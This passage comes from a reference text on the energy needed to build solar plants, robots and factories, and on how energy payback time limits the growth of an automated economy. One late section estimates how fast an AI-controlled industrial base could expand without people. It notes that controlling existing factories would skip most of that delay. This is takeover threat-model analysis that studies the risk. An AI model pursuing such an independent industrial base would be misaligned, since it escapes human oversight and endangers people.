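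Panels without silicon need much less energy for their materials. First Solar's latest cadmium telluride panels contain about 70 kg of semiconductor per megawatt. Their glass, steel rails and plastic take about 1,100 GJ per megawatt, not counting the factory's own electricity.

Inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, add little. According to IEA PVPS, a 100 kW inverter contains about 41 kg of aluminum, 12 kg of copper and 9 kg of steel. A 1 MW plant needs seven or eight, and they last about 15 years.

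The battery row is the least certain. At the world average yield for ground-mounted plants, 1 MW of panels generates 3.7 MWh a day. Storing 60% of that for the evening and night takes about 2.5 MWh of batteries, including some capacity that operators leave unused. The table uses an assumed value of 0.6 GJ to make each kilowatt-hour of capacity, and published estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

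Building the power line takes significant energy only over long distances. A 500 kV direct-current line carrying 3,000 MW contains roughly 16 tonnes of aluminum and 55 tonnes of steel per kilometer. A 100 km line takes about 90 GJ per megawatt, and a 1,000 km line takes about 900 GJ per megawatt, nearly as much as the supports.

About two fifths of the 3,710 GJ of final energy is electricity. The rest is mostly coal, oil and gas, so an economy without fossil fuels could not build today's solar plant with today's processes. If a 40% efficient power station supplied the electricity, building the plant would take about 6,000 GJ of primary energy. The 3,710 GJ equals about nine months of the plant's output at the world average yield.

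### A humanoid robot

Suppose a humanoid robot contains 50 kg of metal, mostly aluminum to keep its limbs light.

| Metal | Weight (kg) | GJ per tonne | GJ per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 30 | 87 | 2.6 |
| Steel | 15 | 24 | 0.4 |
| Copper | 5 | 48 | 0.2 |
| Total | 50 | | 3.2 |

Making the aluminum in one robot takes 2.6 GJ, as much energy as the robot uses in a month if it draws 1 kW. Making all its metals takes as much as the robot uses in about five weeks. A billion such robots would need 30 million tonnes of aluminum, or 40% of what the world's smelters made in 2025.

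The sum leaves out the parts that are hardest to make. A 2 kWh battery would add about 1.2 GJ at the rate used for the solar plant. The motors need perhaps 3 kg of rare-earth magnets, which might take 0.7 GJ to make. If the robot's computer, motor controllers and sensors used a tenth of a 300 mm wafer, making those chips would take 200 kWh, or another 0.7 GJ. That brings the robot to about 6 GJ, nearly half of it for parts other than the 50 kg of metal.

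The robot may also depend on processors in a data center. Fabricating one 700 W processor takes 33 kWh, but the memory chips stacked beside it can have ten times as much silicon area. If the memory takes the same energy per square centimeter, fabricating both takes about 1 GJ.

These additions are rough, but even if the true values were three times higher, the robot would take less energy to build than it uses in a year of continuous work (32 GJ). The supply of chips, magnets and precise gears is more likely to limit robot production than the energy needed to make the materials.

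### From a tonne of metal to a finished part

Factories buy more metal than their products contain. Presses cut shapes out of sheet and leave scrap around them, foundries trim off the metal that hardened in the channels feeding the mold, and machine tools cut chips away from solid blocks. By common estimates, about a quarter of the world's liquid steel and two fifths of its liquid aluminum become scrap before they reach a finished product.

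The energy this adds depends on where the scrap goes. Let y be the share of the purchased metal that ends up in the part. Each tonne of parts then leaves (1/y − 1) tonnes of scrap. If the factory sends this scrap back for remelting and buys the same alloy again, the energy per tonne of parts is:

E = E_new + (1/y − 1) · (E_remelt + b · E_new) + E_shaping

Here b is the share of the scrap that burns in the remelting furnace and has to be replaced with new metal. The table applies the formula to aluminum, with 5 GJ per tonne for remelting. It assumes that 3% of ordinary scrap and 10% of thin machining chips burn.

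| Aluminum part | Metal that ends up in the part | Remelting scrap (GJ per tonne of parts) | Replacing burned metal | Shaping | Total with new metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extruded profile | 75% | 2 | 1 | 5 | 95 |
| Stamped sheet | 50% | 5 | 3 | 12 | 107 |
| Machined from a solid block | 10% | 45 | 78 | 27 | 237 |

Ordinary forming adds 10 to 25% to the energy needed to produce new aluminum, while heavy machining nearly triples it. Cutting itself takes only about 0.3 GJ per tonne of chips, but the shaping figure for machining is based on an assumed total of ten times that, to include coolant pumps, drives and idle time.

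The robot's aluminum parts would take 7.1 GJ if machined from solid blocks, compared with 2.6 GJ for the bare metal. Extruded parts would take 2.9 GJ, and castings probably about the same. Prototype makers often machine parts because molds are expensive, but a factory making millions of robots would cast most of the parts.

The formula assumes that the alloys stay separate. If chips from several alloys mix and end up in lower-grade castings, the part maker needs new aluminum for the whole block, which takes 870 GJ per tonne of finished parts at a 10% yield. The casting industry saves some of that energy because it needs less new metal.

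If a stamped steel part uses only half of its sheet, remelting the scrap adds about 6 GJ per tonne to the 24 GJ needed for the new metal. Scrap losses barely affect the solar plant, because its steel posts and aluminum frames are simple rolled and extruded shapes.

### A factory and a smelter

A single-story factory with moderately heavy machinery might contain the following per square meter of floor. The concrete figures come from the earlier example of a 20 cm thick floor with footings that weigh as much as the floor, and the other figures are illustrative.

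| Part | Weight (kg per square meter) | GJ per square meter |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete floor and footings | 960 | 0.4 |
| Steel frame, reinforcement, roof and walls | 80 | 1.9 |
| Machines, counted as steel | 200 | 4.8 |
| Copper in motors and wiring | 5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,245 | 7.3 |

Concrete makes up three quarters of the factory's weight but only 5% of the energy needed to build it. Steel accounts for more than 90% of the energy, mostly in the machines. Counting the machines as plain steel underestimates the energy, because making precision parts wastes more metal and the machines also contain electronics.

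One thousand square kilometers of such factories, roughly the floor space of all US manufacturing, would take about 7 billion GJ to build. That is less than a fifth of what the steel industry uses in a year. The factories would contain 280 million tonnes of steel, equal to 15% of world steel output in 2025.

The longer a factory runs, the less the energy used to build it adds to each product. A car plant has very roughly one square meter of floor for each car it makes in a year. If a robot factory needed the same space per robot, the building and machines would add 7.3 GJ to each robot if their energy were spread over one year of production, and 0.7 GJ if it were spread over ten. Only the lower figure is small compared with the energy needed to build the robot itself, and the figure for a fast-growing economy would be closer to 7.3 GJ.

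Life-cycle inventories for solar panels spread the mass of the production machinery over everything it makes in its working life. IEA PVPS assigns 37 g of machinery to each kilogram of silicon crystal and 6 g to each kilogram of polysilicon from the Siemens process. If the machinery is counted as steel, making these amounts takes well under 1% of the energy needed to make a wafer.

A smelter uses so much energy that the energy needed to make its own materials matters less. A 450 kA aluminum cell making 1,240 tonnes a year, together with its share of the building, might contain 120 tonnes of steel, 50 tonnes of aluminum conductors, 65 tonnes of carbon and 400 tonnes of concrete. Producing those materials takes about 9,700 GJ, nearly half of it for the conductors. About a month of the cell's aluminum output takes as much energy to produce.

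### The machine or its power supply

A machine that runs on solar power also needs panels, and for most electrical equipment the panels take more energy to build than the machine does. At the world average yield, supplying 1 kW continuously requires 6.6 kW of panels. At 3.7 GJ per kilowatt, these take about 24 GJ to build, not counting batteries.

| Product | Building the product (GJ) | Average power (kW) | Building the solar plant that powers it (GJ) |
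|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot with battery and electronics | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| 700 W processor with memory | 1 | 0.7 | 17 |
| Aluminum cell | 9,700 | 2,000 | 49,000 |
| One square meter of light factory | 7 | 0.05 | 1 |

Materials account for only a small part of the energy that robots and processors require, so better smelters or lighter limbs would save little. Reducing their power use would save more. If a robot used 0.75 kW instead of 1 kW, the solar plant supplying it would take 6 GJ less energy to build, which is as much as it takes to build the robot.

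The same is true of smelters. Saving 1 MWh per tonne of aluminum in the example cell would cut its average power by about 140 kW. This would save about 3,500 GJ in building solar plants, over a third of the energy needed to make the cell's materials.

Light factories are the exception because they contain a lot of steel and use little power. The energy needed to make each tonne of steel therefore matters for them, as it does for bridges, warehouses and other structures that use hardly any power.

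The energy needed to make materials constrains generators, batteries and long power lines most directly. A solar plant has to supply the energy for its own replacement and for every other machine in the economy, so any saving in its silicon, steel, glass or aluminum leaves more power for growth.

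## Energy payback time as a limit on growth

A generator's energy payback time, T, is the energy it takes to build divided by the energy it delivers in a year. Each megawatt of the solar plant in the previous section takes 3,710 GJ of final energy to build and delivers about 4,860 GJ of electricity a year, so the payback time is 0.76 years, or nine months. Batteries and 100 km of power line raise the energy needed to 5,300 GJ per megawatt and the payback time to 13 months.

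Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a generator delivers over its whole life, divided by the energy used to build it. Lloyd and Forest (2010) express EROI as lifetime divided by payback time. A plant with a payback time of one year and a life of 30 years has an EROI of 30. Extending its life to 60 years would double its EROI without changing its payback time. A fast-growing economy gains little from the extra 30 years, because it needs the energy now.

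Financial payback, the time a plant takes to earn back its price, is much longer than energy payback. At an assumed price of €600 per kilowatt and €0.05 per kWh of electricity sold, a solar plant with the world average yield needs about nine years. Most of the price covers wages, equipment, land and profit, and only a small part covers energy.

### The growth formula

Suppose a fleet of generators delivers P gigajoules a year and its owners spend all of it on building more generators. Each gigajoule of new yearly output costs T gigajoules to build, so output grows at the rate:

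dP/dt = P / T

The solution is exponential growth at a rate λ = 1/T, so the fleet doubles every ln 2 × T, or about 0.69T. This is less than one payback time because the first new plants help to build later ones. If T is one year, the fleet doubles in about eight months.

Reinvesting all of a fleet's energy output in new power plants would leave none for homes, computers or other uses. If the owners reinvest only a share f, the growth rate falls to f/T, where T is the energy payback time. At f = 30%, a fleet with a one-year payback time doubles every 2.3 years.

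### Wear, delay and factories

Generators also wear out. If a fleet loses 1/L of its capacity each year, the growth rate becomes:

λ = f/T − 1/L

With a payback time of one year and a life of 30 years, the fleet must use 3.3% of its output to stay the same size. The formula assumes that plants of every age are equally likely to fail. If every plant lasted exactly 30 years, retirements would hardly slow a fleet growing at 30% a year, because few of its plants would have reached that age. For the same reason, scrap from worn-out machines supplies little of a fast-growing economy's steel.

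Builders also spend energy before a plant starts running. If they spend it τ years ahead, the plants that start today used energy from a time when the fleet was smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ). With everything reinvested, the growth rate then satisfies:

λ · T · e^(λτ) = 1

Finally, a fleet that grows faster needs more factories to make its panels, steel and cables, and building those factories takes energy too. Let C be the energy needed to build factories that can turn out one generator a year, divided by that generator's yearly output. The units of C are years squared. The growth rate then satisfies:

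λ · (T + λC) = 1

The λC term grows with λ because factories in a fast-growing economy have had less time to spread the energy used to build them over their products. Building the aluminum cell in the previous section takes about as much energy as making one month of its output. If the factories that supply a solar plant averaged three months, C would be 0.25.

The table shows each correction applied separately to a payback time of one year, then all of them together. The last row uses the formula (λ + 1/L) · (T + λC) · e^(λτ) = f.

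| Case | Doubling time, all output reinvested | Doubling time, 30% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 8.3 months | 2.3 years |
| Plants last 30 years | 8.6 months | 2.6 years |
| Energy spent six months ahead | 11.8 months | 2.6 years |
| Factories included, C = 0.25 | 10.0 months | 2.5 years |
| All three | 13.7 months | 3.1 years |

Delay and factories matter most when growth is fast. At 30% reinvestment, the reinvested share affects the result far more than the three corrections combined.

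### Electricity or primary energy

Published payback times usually count a plant's output as the fuel that other power stations would have burned to make the same electricity. Louwen, van Sark and colleagues (2016), in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*, use a conversion factor of 0.311, so a megawatt-hour from a solar panel counts as 3.2 MWh of primary energy. For the 1 MW solar plant, with power stations that are 40% efficient, the choice makes this difference:

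| Energy to build the plant | Yearly output | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, 6,000 GJ | Primary, 12,150 GJ | 6 months |
| Final, 3,710 GJ | Electricity, 4,860 GJ | 9 months |
| Primary, 6,000 GJ | Electricity, 4,860 GJ | 15 months |

The six-month figure measures how soon a panel saves as much fuel as its makers burned. An economy that runs only on solar power has no fuel to save, so the nine-month figure is a better guide for it. That figure is still approximate, because it assumes that an electric furnace needs as many gigajoules as the fuel it replaces. This is nearly true of steel made with hydrogen, but a fully electric cement plant needs more.

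Mixing figures that count output as electricity with figures that count it as primary energy leads to errors. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) defines EROI as electricity output divided by primary energy input, and finds values of 15 to 18 for large solar plants in Central Europe. It also converts a published payback time of about one year into an EROI of 30. That payback time counts output as primary energy, so most of the apparent gap between 30 and 15 comes from the different ways of counting output.

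### Payback times of present plants

Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, put the energy payback time of solar systems at about one year, depending on location. For rooftop systems in Europe, Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*, give 1.0 year for single-crystal silicon panels and 0.8 years for cadmium telluride panels. Both groups count output as primary energy.

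Energy payback time depends on location. A 2021 press release on the German science news service idw gives 0.44 years for rooftop solar panels in India and 1.42 years in Canada, about three times as long. Stronger sunlight in India explains only part of the difference. India's coal-heavy grid also burns more fuel per kWh than Canada's, which relies on hydropower, so the same solar electricity probably counts as saving more primary energy in India.

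The system boundary matters about as much. Stucki and colleagues report that a rooftop system requires 0.44 MJ of fossil energy for each kWh it delivers over 30 years. That is 13 GJ per kilowatt of panels, about twice the 6 GJ calculated in the previous section. Their figure includes replacement inverters and long supply chains, and it describes small systems with panels from around 2022. If the ratio of primary to final energy is the same as for the 1 MW plant, 13 GJ of primary energy is about 8 GJ of final energy, which gives a payback time of 1.7 years at the world average yield.

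Newer panels should have shorter energy payback times. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) gives 19.7 g of carbon dioxide per kWh for a rooftop system, compared with 35.8 g in the 2023 data. Cleaner electricity and a new background database may explain some of that drop, but factories now also use less silicon and less energy. One year is therefore a reasonable round value for T, and about nine months to a year and a half is a plausible range.

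Typical material weights and the energy intensities in this reference give a rough comparison for other kinds of power plant. All figures are per megawatt of capacity and count final energy as the input and electricity as the output. Wind turbines also contain about 12 tonnes of glass fiber and resin, 3 of copper and 1 of aluminum.

| Plant | Steel (tonnes) | Concrete (tonnes) | Energy for materials (GJ) | Electricity per year (GJ) | Payback time |
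|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 40 | 30 | 3,710 | 4,860 | 9 months |
| Wind, on land | 120 | 400 | 4,200 | 11,000 | 4 to 5 months |
| Nuclear | 60 | 500 | 1,600 | 28,400 | 3 weeks |
| Coal | 50 | 160 | 1,300 | 18,900 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Gas | 30 | 100 | 760 | 18,900 | 2 weeks |

The wind figure agrees with a statement by the Stanford energy researcher Sally Benson that a turbine recovers the energy invested in it within a few months. Scientific American quoted the statement in 2014 from a university press release. *A comparative analysis of energy costs*, a meta-analysis of life-cycle studies, also finds that wind takes less energy than solar panels.

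The nuclear, coal and gas figures are too low because they leave out the machining of turbines and pressure vessels, and the mines, wells and pipelines that supply fuel. Including these probably raises the figures to between one and three months. The figures also exclude the fuel itself. A gas plant turns at most about 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so it would never pay back its energy inputs if they included fuel.

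A fleet of power plants with a short energy payback time can still grow slowly if the plants take years to build. For reactors with a payback time of five weeks, the simple formula gives a doubling time of 24 days. But if the energy to build each reactor is used four years before it starts, the fleet takes a year to double. A fleet of solar plants with ten times the payback time and a six-month delay doubles about as fast.

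Storage can lengthen the payback time of solar and wind power far more than the batteries in the previous section did. Beck models a Central European supply that is 80% wind and 20% solar. Its EROI is 10.7 to 16.0 without storage and 0.7 to 2.3 with 24 hours of batteries. An EROI of 2 over 30 years means a payback time of 15 years, so such a fleet would need a decade to double even if all its energy output were reinvested. Central Europe is a hard case because it has long, dark, windless spells in winter. An economy free to choose its sites would build in deserts near the equator, where a few hours of storage cover most nights.

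### When the solar industry used more energy than it made

The idea of a generator that reproduces itself dates from the 1970s. In 1977 the US panel maker Solarex studied a "Solar Breeder", a panel factory that runs on its own panels, for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays*, Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues (1977) calculated an energy payback time of 6.4 years for panels on the ground and cited an estimate of 40 years for spacecraft panels.

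They also calculated that the panels sold by such a factory would repay all the energy invested in it after 1.4 payback times, or about nine years, if the factory made everything it used and never expanded. Expansion delayed repayment. In a simulation with better technology, where the factory kept 30% of its panels to expand, the energy returned by its customers' panels stayed below its energy debt for all 30 simulated years.

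Later researchers turned this into a rule for whole industries. According to Louwen and colleagues, Grimmer raised the issue in 1981, and a 2004 study of India by Mathur, Bansal and Wagner concluded that silicon solar power could sustain growth of only about 7% a year. That study assumed a fixed payback time, but payback times have since fallen steeply. Pearce (2009), quoted in No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012), used the term "energy cannibalism" for an industry that grows faster than 1/T and so consumes the output of its existing plants. *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth* (Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi, 2010) distinguished the critical growth rate, at which a fleet yields no net energy, from the lower rate at which it yields the most.

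The solar industry grew faster than the critical rate for years. An industry with a continuous growth rate λ and an energy payback time T uses λT times as much energy as its plants produce. From 1975 to 2015 solar capacity grew by 45% a year, a λ of 0.37, so the industry could produce a surplus only once its payback time fell below 2.7 years. Louwen and colleagues put the payback time at about 5 years in 1992 and about 1 year by the mid-2010s. They reviewed 40 life-cycle studies and found that the energy needed per watt of capacity fell by 12 to 13% with each doubling of installed capacity.

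Researchers disagree by a few years about when the photovoltaic industry broke even on energy. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford found that it used 75% more energy than it produced around 2008, and that 2012 was probably the turning point, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). Golden's *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (2013) describes the same result. Making up the energy deficit from earlier years takes longer. Slides from the MIT Energy Initiative's *Making Good Energy Choices* (2016) date that to 2015–2017, while Louwen and colleagues think it had probably happened by 2011. The estimates differ partly because Dale and Benson counted electricity, while Louwen and colleagues counted primary energy.

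Slower growth would have kept the energy debt smaller. But Louwen pointed out in Carbon Commentary's *Solar panels now pay back the energy used to make them* (2016) that the payback time would also have fallen more slowly, because manufacturers cut their energy use as they gain experience. Solar power now grows by about 27% a year, according to Philipps and Warmuth. At that rate, with a payback time of one year, the industry uses about a quarter as much energy as its panels generate.

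### An upper bound, not a forecast

The solar industry grew faster than 1/T because coal and gas plants supplied the additional energy it needed. A single industry can do this as long as the rest of the economy has energy to spare, so the limit applies only when the growing fleet supplies most of the energy used to build it.

Existing power supplies could therefore give an automated economy a fast start. One percent of the world's final energy use is about 4 billion GJ a year, enough to build roughly 800 GW of solar plants a year, with batteries and power lines. If existing supplies provided the energy to build the first plants, the payback time would matter only after solar had become a large part of world supply.

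The formula also assumes that everything except energy is free and available on time. An economy with a one-year payback time could take far longer than eight months to double if it ran short of chips, machine tools, transformers or land, or if its owners preferred to use the power for something else. The payback time therefore sets only an upper limit on the growth rate and does not predict the actual rate.

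## Doubling times estimated for an automated economy

The argument that energy would limit the growth of an automated economy has four steps:

1. Robots, factories and generators need bulk materials, mainly steel, aluminum, copper, cement and silicon.
2. Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make each material.
3. That energy must come from generators, which contain the same materials.
4. The economy therefore can't grow faster than 1/T, where T is the energy payback time of its generators.

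### Weak points in the argument

Software and services can grow without more tonnes of metal, so the argument applies to physical output, not income. Smaller machines might also avoid the need for materials. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder, wrote that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller, and estimated that such an economy could double in about five weeks. But the engineer excluded ovens and electric motors. Smelters and kilns count as ovens, and small ones waste heat, as Qasim's trial kiln did.

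Average plants use about three times the physical minimum energy for steel and aluminum, nine times for polysilicon and more than 40 times for copper. Physical limits would therefore allow much faster growth than today's plants do, and lighter generators could shorten the payback time even if smelters did not improve.

Generators that burn fuel are the largest exception. Coal and gas plants produce as much energy as went into their materials within weeks or a few months, so the limit that solar panels set does not apply to an economy that burns fuel. Oil would run out first. Binder estimates that about 1.5 trillion barrels remain, and that building a second copy of the world's present buildings and equipment would take 0.7 to 1 trillion. An economy five times today's size would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. Natural gas would become a constraint at eight to ten times today's size. Coal would last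 far longer, but burning that much of it would severely damage the climate. These estimates assume today's production methods. Electric trucks, or liquid fuel made from coal, would relieve the oil shortage.

Even if every step is correct, steelworks, machine shops and chip plants have to expand along with the generators, and estimating how much this slows growth requires a model of the whole economy.

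### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann wrote down such a model in the 1930s. It contains a list of production processes, each of which turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. The only choice is the scale at which to run each process. The economy is closed, so nothing comes from outside, as *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains. A steady growth factor ρ is possible if, for every good:

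s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … ≥ ρ · (s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the scale of process 1, a₁ is the amount of the good it makes and b₁ is the amount it uses up. The highest possible ρ is the economy's maximum growth factor, and the economy can expand only if this factor is above 1.

A simple example economy has two processes. In one, a generator runs for a year and produces a year's energy. In the other, workers or robots spend a year using that much energy to build a new generator. The economy grows fastest, at 62% a year, with 62 generators under construction for every 100 running. The formula λ = 1/T gives 172% a year for the same one-year payback time, and the whole difference is due to delay.

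*Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes turnpike theorems, which show that the best long-run plans nearly coincide with the path of fastest expansion. A planner therefore does best to build up the fast-growing industries first, whatever the final goal. The model's closed economy never matched a real country, because real countries can't manufacture workers, but it fits an automated economy much better.

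### Binder's calculation

Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, filled in the model with real industries. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains that the economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables in the 1930s, and that the latest detailed US tables describe 402 industries in 2017. The calculation uses the 398 for which the tables track both the industry and its main product. If nobody consumes or exports anything, output has three uses:

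x = A·x + D·x + λ·B·x

The list x holds each industry's yearly output in dollars. A·x is the ore, electricity and other inputs that industries use up, D·x is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and λ·B·x is the new equipment that an economy growing at the rate λ must install. Every industry can have positive output at only one value of λ, which is the maximum growth rate.

Binder then replaced workers with two new industries, robots and data centers. A $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost continuously. A server with eight processors, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data center, replaces about 130 workers. The server figure is less certain because it depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000.

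The table adds one correction at a time, for plants that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers in place of workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Higher costs for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
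| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |

If plants ran for the hours that US plants actually do, the rate in the second row would be 0.56, which means doubling in 15 months. The essay states that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers would not significantly affect growth, but in the series that increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, construction from 4.7% to 20%, and metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

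Declining ore grades would slow growth only slightly. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much equipment per tonne, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75, because these mines are a tiny part of the economy. This test leaves the mines' energy use unchanged, but even if poorer ore doubled the energy needed for copper, a solar plant would take only 3 or 4% more energy to build.

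Binder also calculated how fast the economy could grow with methods better suited to robots. He removed offices and other things that only human staff need, assumed better management and cheaper machines, and let industries choose among production methods used from 1947 to 2017. The growth rate rose to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. Older methods helped because they used more labor and less machinery. But many also used more fuel, as steelmaking did in the 1960s, and that would matter a great deal if the energy had to come from new solar panels.

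### What energy does to the growth rate

Binder later calculated a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment must run to make enough of the industry's own product to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. He again removed the capital that only serves human staff, and ran the model both with today's energy supply and with solar panels supplying all the energy.

| | Today's energy supply | All electric, with solar power |
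|---|---|---|
| Payback, oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback, power generation | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Payback, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Growth rate of the whole economy (per year) | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

With today's energy, the economy could grow at only 1.15 per year, although even the slowest industry, oil and gas extraction, could grow at 9 per year by itself. The economy grows more slowly because every industry also needs buildings, machines and vehicles from the others. With solar power, the power industry could grow at no more than 0.64 per year by itself, so it accounts for most of the slowdown compared with today's energy.

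The payback time of 1.57 years is about twice the nine months estimated from the weights of a solar plant's materials. The tables include energy that the weight-based estimate omits, such as the energy used for construction, machinery and business services. But they infer energy use from dollars spent, which is less reliable than using the weights of materials. The true value probably lies between the two estimates.

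If energy were free, the growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five or six months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. Cheaper energy therefore helps a solar economy far more than one that burns fuel.

The figure of 0.48 is uncertain, and growth on solar power with today's technology is more likely to be below it than above it. Binder's first model gave 0.61 for solar power without batteries, even though it still included offices, and 0.37 with four hours of batteries. Smelters and kilns, however, need power all night. The model also assumed that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, which is reasonable for engines but not for heavy industry. Hydrogen steelmaking uses only a little less final energy than the best blast furnace plants, and an all-electric cement plant uses more than an ordinary coal-fired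 one.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder also modeled the transition from the present US economy, holding consumption at today's level. In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power generation is already a large industry and expanding it takes a lot of equipment.

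### How soon a robot pays for itself

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, reached a similar answer with much simpler arithmetic. One method divides the value of US factories and equipment by the value manufacturers add each year. In 2022 these were $5.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion, so the capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect skilled AI management to speed this up two- to fourfold, and conclude that the number of robots could double in roughly a year or less.

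The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. Building new factories quickly costs more than using existing ones, which raises the estimate to one or two years, but cheap AI labor lowers it to about one.

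*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot would pay for itself in under six months, assuming running costs of $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and wear. Binder gets six weeks, assuming a $30,000 robot. All of these figures value the robot's work at today's wages. Wages for the same work would fall as robots multiplied, so the payback time in dollars indicates how attractive the first robots would be, but is a much weaker guide to how fast robots could build more robots once there were a million.

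The agreement on one doubling a year is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method based on factory capital, and describe their own note as rough.

### Objections to a yearly doubling

The 2017 tables measure production in dollars, which track tonnes and kilowatt-hours only while prices are stable, and growth this fast would change prices. The equipment data are coarser than the rest, covering about 70 groups of industries, so a specialized factory is assigned the average equipment of its group. Tables for other countries offer a partial check. Assuming free labor and current working hours, Binder found doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany across 16 rich countries. This suggests that the errors are closer to a factor of two than a factor of ten, though the comparison omits China, the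 largest producer of most of the materials.

Full reinvestment is unrealistic, since Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and argues that competition between countries and companies would keep reinvestment high. That is plausible in an arms race but less so otherwise. Demand might also run out. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough for three or four doublings. Growth beyond that would need buyers with other aims, such as armies.

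Chip plants are harder to judge because dollar figures leave out some of their constraints. A single company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a new plant needs months of adjustment before it works well. Data centers make up only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing modeled economy, so it could spend much more on them. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, since extra spending could make up for long lead times, but he has not tested this in detail.

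Permits and construction could limit growth more than ore or robots. In the series, an average delay of two years for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. Binder's fastest scenarios assume no regulatory delay, and he argues that growth would move to whichever country allowed it. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

Most economists expect much slower growth than these estimates imply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. It was 3.5% in a scenario of rapid progress that included robots doing every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to the world in 2030. AI experts expected 5.3% by 2050 in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the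 Bust, Many Expect*.

Part of the gap comes from what each side measures. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it to GDP. Goods that become very cheap count for less and less in GDP, so factory output could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. This can't explain the whole gap, because output on that scale would transform incomes too. The economists probably also doubt that the factories would be built.

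One reason for doubt is that tasks depend on one another in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the ones that improve slowly hold back total output. Binder answers that if people still had to do one in twenty tasks, everyone could move to those tasks and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This assumes people can retrain for the remaining tasks. If they need rare skills, such as repairing chip-making machines, workers would run short much sooner.

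Others distrust the whole approach. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes forecasts built on a model in which output is proportional to capital. Binder's calculation divides capital into hundreds of kinds, but it still assumes that output is proportional to capital within each industry. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, one side warned that growth models become unreliable far outside past experience, and the other replied that growth has sped up enormously before. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analyses show such growth to be possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the calculation shows that materials and machines alone would not keep growth to a few percent, but not whether anyone would build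 such an economy.

### Building an industrial base without people

The same numbers are relevant to the idea that heavy industry would slow down an AI system trying to do without people. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover depend on new infrastructure under AI control, so faster industrial growth would bring the danger sooner. Suppose the system starts with a self-sufficient base drawing 1 GW of continuous power, about as much as the Qatalum smelter.

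| Power the base must reach | Doubling every 7 months | Every 12 months | Every 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 4 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| Today's world electricity supply (about 3,650 GW) | 7 years | 12 years | 17 years |

Starting small and alone would thus delay such a system by years, and possibly by well over a decade if it relied on solar power. The true delay would probably be longer, because von Neumann's model assumes that processes can run at any scale. A closed base needs at least one of everything, including mines, smelters and a chip plant, and many of these work badly when small.

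A system that could buy from existing factories, or control them, would skip most of the doublings in the table. It would still need robots to replace the people who run those factories, but Binder expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of full automation. The need to build its own industry would therefore delay the system mainly for as long as people refused to supply it.

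## Lighter and shorter-lived generators

A generator's energy payback time depends on the energy per tonne of its materials and the tonnes needed per watt. Better smelters can cut the energy per tonne of aluminum by less than a factor of three before reaching the thermodynamic minimum. The weight per watt could fall much further. A silicon panel weighs about 12.5 kg per square meter, but its light-absorbing wafers account for only 0.3 kg of that. Most of the rest is glass, which protects the cells for 25 to 30 years.

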